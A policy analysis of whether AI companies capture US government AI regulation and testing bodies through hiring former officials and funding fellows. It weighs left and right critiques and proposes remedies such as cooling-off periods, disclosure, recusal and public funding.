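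The left-leaning Revolving Door Project argues that AI companies hire former officials to get weak regulation and lucrative contracts. It wants the next Democratic administration to keep senior people from AI companies out of jobs in AI policy and procurement. A related worry, which the project's newsletter doesn't raise, is that officials who hope to work at OpenAI have a reason not to annoy it while they are still in government.

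Both motives are plausible, but the newsletter names no government decision that a former or serving official changed to suit an AI company. Former officials' influence is also hard to separate from ordinary lobbying. According to the project's figures, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, and both also paid outside firms.

On the right, Senator Ted Cruz is more worried about strict rules. In a letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he argued that Biden's executive order on AI would chill innovation and protect established companies. He also said that officials with close ties to those companies might be receiving AI firms' sensitive data. But the order required developers of powerful models and owners of very large computing clusters to report, including the officials'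 former employers.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until early 2026, has made a similar case against Anthropic. He accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In March 2026 he pointed out that Biden's AI staff had gone to work there, in a post quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group. He believes a federal regulator would work like a "DMV for AI" (the office that licenses American drivers), with models waiting for approval while China moved ahead.

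In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Kahn accepts that large companies can comply with regulation more easily, but notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The exemptions address much of Sacks's complaint about start-ups, but they don't help a company that grows past the threshold and has to compete with Anthropic under the same rules.

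The queue that Sacks feared began to form in 2026, under the administration he had advised. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the result "de facto licensing". Former Biden officials at Anthropic did not create it, and Anthropic was the first company it harmed. Sacks's own career raises the question he asks of others, because start-up investors can gain from light regulation. Axios reported that he left his post to join the president's council of science advisers.

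People on both the left and the right object to donors who pay for policy work. In 2025 Dustin Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner. He can no longer profit from the stake personally, but the charity now has more to give away when Anthropic does well. If the charity also funds researchers who advise on AI rules, it has a conflict of interest too.

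The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes a critic who sees a conflict of interest in placing externally funded fellows in Congress. Horizon replies that its fellowship doesn't pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their views. Even without such screening, people who worry about AI may be more likely to apply.

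### Tests for capture

A fair test for capture has to specify in advance what a captured government would do. The Revolving Door Project would expect weak rules and generous contracts, while Sacks would expect strict rules that only a rich company can follow. If both count as proof, no policy record could show that capture had not occurred.

Testers captured by the industry would be expected to go easy on companies where they have worked, have friends or hope to work. In June 2026 the US centre reportedly rejected Anthropic's first fixes, even though the centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had joined the company. This is only weak evidence against leniency, because the White House had already made its low opinion of Anthropic clear, so a harsh finding was safer for the staff.

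Published test scores are not much better evidence. The UK institute rated Mythos's hacking abilities very highly, but a company selling a tool for cyber defence might welcome that rating. Reports of broken safeguards are more embarrassing, but outsiders see only those the institute and the companies choose to publish.

Captured officials would also be likely to write rules that favour their past or future employers. The chip controls are the closest fit, but shared beliefs explain them better than a reward arranged in advance. The controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, and Chhabra later joined the company, while Buchanan now advises it. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the controls. But Buchanan said that many in the group had argued for them in 2019 and 2020, before Anthropic raised its first funding. The controls also helped every other American lab and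 hurt Nvidia, which was worth hundreds of billions of dollars and lobbied hard against them.

Finally, if companies could capture the government by hiring its former officials, well-connected companies should escape decisions that hurt them. Anthropic has hired more former senior Biden officials than any AI company except OpenAI, yet the Pentagon blacklisted it, the White House reportedly had Burns removed for having worked at Anthropic, and the Commerce Department forced its best models offline. Anthropic has not captured the Trump administration. This doesn't answer the Revolving Door Project's concern about a future Democratic government, when the former officials' friends would be back in power.

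The testing bodies could run a better check themselves by having former OpenAI employees and their colleagues grade the same transcripts of a model's behaviour, first with the company's name removed and later with it shown. If only the former employees became more lenient towards OpenAI once they saw the name, that would be good evidence of bias. The test would cost little, and neither body is known to have tried it.

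It wouldn't catch a bias in which questions people ask. Irving later blamed his "AI lab blinders" for his low opinion of research done elsewhere. People like him can be honest about their old employer's models and still keep its assumptions about which risks are worth testing for. This seems a more likely problem than officials doing favours for a company, and conflict-of-interest rules do little to prevent it. Hiring people from several labs and from universities would help more.

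### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it guards against | Effect on recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off periods | Favours for a future employer | Deters technical staff, whose knowledge dates quickly |
| Disclosure | Hidden funders and shareholdings | Little, unless opponents use it to attack people |
| Recusal | Favours for a past or current employer | Small in a large team, serious in a small one |
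| Fixed terms | Staff growing too close to the companies they test | Attracts lab staff who want to return |
| Independent public funding | Dependence on donors and labs | Helps, at taxpayers' expense |

A long cooling-off period is the hardest of these on researchers. The UK institute estimated in February 2026 that AI's cyber abilities were growing almost sixfold a year, so a tester who spent a year away from the field would have a lot to relearn, and might have no salary during that time. A short gap is easier to accept. Irving started at the institute about four months after accepting the job, and spent some of that time travelling with his family. Governments could reserve long bans for directors and only stop junior researchers from dealing with their old colleagues for a while.

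Disclosure is much less burdensome. Cruz complained that the National Science Foundation had asked for money to help support 1,630 borrowed staff without disclosing which organisations they came from. A public list of each person's home employer, funder and dates would have answered his complaint. Such a list carries a political risk, since Burns's case shows that an administration can disqualify someone because of a past employer. Naming only senior staff and giving just numbers for junior staff would reduce that risk.

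Whether recusal is practical depends on the size of the team. Suppose a team has twelve testers, four each from OpenAI, Anthropic and universities. If each avoids only their former employer, eight can test an OpenAI or Anthropic model. If the former lab staff must avoid all evaluations, as Christiano must while he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, only the four from universities can. Avoiding only the former employer is usually enough for someone who has sold their shares and holds no other post.

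Fixed terms can make conflicts of interest worse, because a researcher on a two-year contract knows from the first day that they will need another job, quite possibly at a company they are testing. A government that relies on such contracts should offer good researchers a permanent post before they start looking for other work.

Public funding is the only remedy here that both reduces dependence and makes recruitment easier. If a fellow costs $150,000 a year (a figure assumed for illustration), Congress could fund all 35 people Horizon is training and placing in 2026 for $5.25 million. That is about half the US centre's budget and very small by federal standards.

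Computing power would cost far more, and the government is becoming more dependent on the labs for it. After the June shutdown, Anthropic promised "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. A centre with $10 million a year can hardly turn that down, but it would then be using Anthropic's computers to help decide whether Anthropic's models are safe. Congress could fix this by paying for the computers, but no rule about changing jobs would.
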